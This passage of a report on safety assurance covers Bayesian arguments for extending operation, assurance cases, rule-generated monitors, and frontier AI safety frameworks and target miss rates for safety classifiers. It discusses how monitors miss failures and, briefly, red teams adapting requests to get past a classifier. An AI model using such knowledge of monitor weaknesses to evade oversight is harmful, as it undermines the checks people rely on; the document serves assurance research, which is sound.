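The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference. Let P be the assessor's confidence, before operation starts, that the design will never cause a mishap. The system has now run for some time without one, and the operator wants to run it for k times as long again. If the design is flawed, let x be the chance that it would have survived the first period. Then

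chance of no further mishap = [P + (1 − P) · x¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P) · x]

Nobody knows x, the chance that a flawed design passes the trial, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest chance of avoiding a mishap in the next period. With P at 92% and k at 5, that value is about 0.69. A much worse design would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next period too. At 0.69, a flawed design that passes the trial has only a 16% chance of then lasting five times as long again. Even in this worst case, the overall chance of no mishap is 95%, so one year without a mishap supports five more years of operation with a fixed fleet.

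A growing fleet uses up the amount of operation this allows in less calendar time. The table is for an operator who wants a 95% chance of no mishap.

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed | Further calendar time, as a multiple of past time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.3 |
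| 100 | 95% | 9 |

In one example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months of operation support 600 more. Five vehicles would take ten years to use up the 600, but if a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses them up in about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year, they last more than 15 months.

A design that never causes a mishap is plausible for a truck in a closed mine with a very simple safety monitor, but not for a car on public roads. For cars, Bishop and colleagues instead assume that the accident rate is probably very low, and use the same formula as an approximation. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident. The operator may then run three times as much as before, so one test car in the first month can become three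 in the second and nine in the third. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

For a learned monitor, "mishap" has to mean an accident or near-accident of the whole system. A single mishap reduces the calculated confidence to zero, so if a missed detection counted as a mishap, the argument would fail at the first miss. Bishop and colleagues defend dropping to zero in early operation, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car that should have one every 100 million kilometres. The system and its use must also stay the same, unless the developers can show that a change has not made the system less safe.

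The first estimate of P can be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5, whose control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), by the same researchers, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation failed.

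The main objection is that early users and bystanders bear the risk of finding out whether the system is safe. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on testing autonomous vehicles, argues that the method, like releasing updates in phases, exposes other road users to undue risk. The formula partly supports this objection. Before any operation, the only guarantee is P, so with P at 92% the people around the first vehicles face up to an 8% chance of a mishap, while the risk in later stages has to stay below 5%.

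If a design is flawed, staging makes its first accident more likely to happen while the fleet is small, so the operator can stop before there are others. This mostly benefits people who come later, and it doesn't make a first accident less likely to happen eventually. The talk proposes extending operation as the safety case gets stronger, instead of relying on accident-free miles. Its slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), call road testing without a driver unsafe and say bootstrapping won't fix this.

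### Assurance cases

A safety case, or more generally an assurance case, gives reviewers the argument as well as the test results. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such a case for a trained component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a road-sign detector. It has six stages:

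1. Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the component must meet.
2. They translate these into requirements for the model. Missing a stop sign is dangerous, but so is reading a sign correctly and placing it on the wrong road, which could make a car stop on a motorway.
3. They decide what data the requirements call for, and collect it.
4. They train the model and record their choices.
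5. They test it on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. They check that it still meets the requirements inside the complete system.

Each stage has a template argument with blanks for the engineers to fill in. If testing reveals a weakness, they go back to the requirements or the data. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which applies it to a pedestrian braking system.

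AMLAS does not determine how low the failure rate has to be. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) explains that AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. In the paper's example, a delivery vehicle must not hit an obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means at most a 10% chance of collision, but it could also mean a 10% chance of avoiding one. A written case lets a reviewer catch such an ambiguity before anyone trains a model to meet the requirement.

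Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, is a stricter way of writing these cases. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for conclusions that follow necessarily from the evidence and assumptions wherever possible. Developers must also search for "defeaters", specific reasons the argument might be wrong. Suppose a case claims that a detector misses fewer than 1% of stop signs, and a reviewer notices that all the test pictures come from sunny cities. The developers can add pictures from elsewhere or limit the claim to sunny cities. They record the objection and their answer in the finished case so that later reviewers can judge both.

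Some doubts remain after this search. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes three kinds of doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds a fourth, contextual doubt. The examples below illustrate them with a stop-sign detector.

| Kind of doubt | What may be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The conclusion may not follow | The case covers day and night but not dusk |
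| Evidential | The evidence may be weak | 0.1% of the test labels may be wrong |
| Interior | A valid step may rest on a false assumption | The calculation treats successive images as independent |
| Contextual | Conditions outside the developer's control may change | The authorities may redesign the sign |

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes software for checking Assurance 2.0 cases and holds that no single measure can express confidence in a case. It recommends that reviewers consider the support for the case, the objections to it and the doubts that remain. That is a sensible way to decide whether to believe an argument, but an operator who has to calculate a risk still needs a number.

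There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support them, acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem reasonable, without conclusive evidence that they work. They also cite the review of the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps to close before arguments for autonomous AI systems support the same level of integrity as those for conventional systems.

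### Monitors generated from written rules

The pedestrian monitor in *Taming Silent Failures*, which caught 29 of 31 failures, uses a detection rule written by engineers rather than a learned one. In the paper's method, FAME, engineers first write a safety rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time. Software then converts the rule into a monitoring program. Here, the rule was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

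In one simulated drive, glare from the low sun caused the detector to miss a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking at close range had vanished. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

People can read such a rule, and an assessor can check by conventional methods whether the program follows it, but the rule may not cover every danger. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had misclassified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover that error. The rule also applies only to objects classified as pedestrians, so a person the detector misses entirely cannot trigger an alarm.

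The paper proposes a further rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. Checking this rule requires knowing which objects are pedestrians. That information is available in a simulator, but a car on the road would need a way other than the detector to recognise them.

The paper presents FAME as a move from "probabilistic performance" to "provable safety", but its evidence for the monitor's effectiveness is statistical. The monitor missed 2 of 31 failures, which puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 19%, too high for SIL 1. The failures also came from deliberately difficult scenarios, so the miss rate is not a PFD for ordinary driving. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, or one drive in 28.

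### Levels and safety cases for frontier AI

The systems discussed so far in this section each have a defined task, whereas frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, have thousands. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that AI developers were borrowing the wrong parts of safety engineering, because methods such as fault trees suit random hardware failures and AI models fail systematically. Khlaaf recommends methods that examine the whole system and rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, such as the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. Khlaaf also says developers should first define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is meant to work properly.

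Khlaaf also calls it "technically infeasible" to measure the safety of software through random failures, which is too strong for a learned monitor because testers can count how many demands it misses. But the recommendation to define the operating conditions is sound, since a PFD applies only to a particular pattern of use. A monitor for one kind of harmful request can have such a pattern, though a general chatbot may not.

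Several AI schemes use levels that resemble SILs. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, which *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) describes as sets of measures for training and deploying models safely. Stricter measures apply once a model passes certain thresholds, for example in its ability to help with weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies. It puts the best current practice at level 1 and says that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

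| Scale | What rises with the level | Failure rate attached |
|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures fall, and development rules get stricter | Yes |
| AI Safety Level | Safety and security measures get stricter | None in the March 2025 version |
| AI Assurance Level | Outsiders can be surer of the audit's findings | None |

An audit at the highest assurance level could therefore establish, with great certainty, that a monitor misses half of all harmful requests.

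*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and that regulators use them to check compliance. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Most published cases are made at release and rest on tests that found nothing dangerous. In established industries, the case begins before design and continues until the system is retired. The three write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions throughout its development, not just because test aircraft didn't crash. They also criticise one case for supporting its claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack"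 with evidence but no argument that the evidence is enough. Without a proper risk assessment, a case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise find that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management.

Feakins and colleagues are right that a safety case written only at release is not enough for a monitor that its developers keep retraining. The safeguards case described earlier partly answers this objection, because its developer keeps a red team working and updates the risk estimate after release. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing, because learned monitors lack aviation's long service record and their safety cases must rely more on tests.

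### Have developers set target miss rates?

Collman and colleagues reviewed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None specified how much risk the company would accept after all precautions or included a process for estimating probabilities. These frameworks therefore set no target miss rate for a monitor. The review does not cover later frameworks or system cards (the reports developers publish about particular models), so a developer may have such a target now.

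The "unreasonable confidence" in the paper's title refers to what the frameworks leave out. Collman and colleagues argue that by planning only for risks they have identified, companies assume that all the others are small enough to ignore. The frameworks also pay too little attention to false negatives in the companies' own tests, which can miss a model's dangerous abilities. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their risk estimates even when they are guesses, and point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

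A numerical guess can look more precise than it is, particularly for a risk as unfamiliar as human extinction. But it lets other people see and challenge what the company believes, which a framework without numbers does not.

Developers can test monitors instead of guessing how often they fail. A developer could state with 95% confidence that, for a described group of users, its classifier misses fewer than 1 in 100 requests for help with making a chemical weapon. It could support this claim by testing 300 representative requests and finding no misses, or about 630 and finding no more than two. The claim would not cover people who adapt their requests to get past the classifier, so the developer would have to report separately how long a red team took to do that.
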